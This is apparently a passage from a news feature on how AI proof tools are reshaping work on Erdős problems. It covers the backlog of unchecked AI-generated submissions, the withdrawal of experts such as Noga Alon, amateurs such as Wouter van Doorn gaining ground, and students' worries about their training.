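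In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) worry that "means reshape ends", with the capabilities of new tools starting to dictate which mathematics people consider significant. One remedy they discuss is for mathematicians to own the benchmarks. If companies are going to chase a target anyway, mathematicians can choose one that rewards work they value, such as work on open-ended problems. Goodhart's law would still apply, but the side effects should be less harmful.

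### What happened to the people working on the list

Tao says Bloom's site now has a backlog of dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have no expert volunteer to check them, and some of the people who submitted them admit that they aren't qualified to. Bloom blames the long, unread papers on users who have an AI generate, check and write up the proof. A specialist could need weeks to read a paper that took its author very little time to produce.

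Some experts have left. Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore." Tao has stepped away from the community to get his own work done. Their absence makes the backlog worse, since they are among the people best able to judge a submission. Alon expects that many good mathematicians, perhaps most, will use the technology, and he isn't hostile to it.

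Amateurs have gained the most. Wouter van Doorn works for a customer service company and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics a decade before he joined the site. In the autumn of 2025 he posted progress he had made on Problem 1102 without AI. Tao replied that he had found a flaw, but van Doorn persuaded him that the argument was right. Van Doorn says the site changed his life, and strangers now invite him to work on problems with them.

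Van Doorn had worked out that argument himself, so commenters deserve some of the credit for what amateurs have achieved. But van Doorn says AI should get most of the credit for many of his recent papers, because the ideas weren't his. He digests, simplifies and generalizes the model's idea, and he thinks his final proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's. Price relies more on others. He says he can't verify the solutions he obtains, and Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can.

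Students may have more to lose than either group. Aougab complains that senior mathematicians who calmly imagine the end of their profession give little thought to people trying to enter it. Some students have told him that their advisers want them to stop learning mathematics the old way and adapt completely to AI. He thinks this is as misguided as it would have been to stop teaching integration when the program Mathematica came out.
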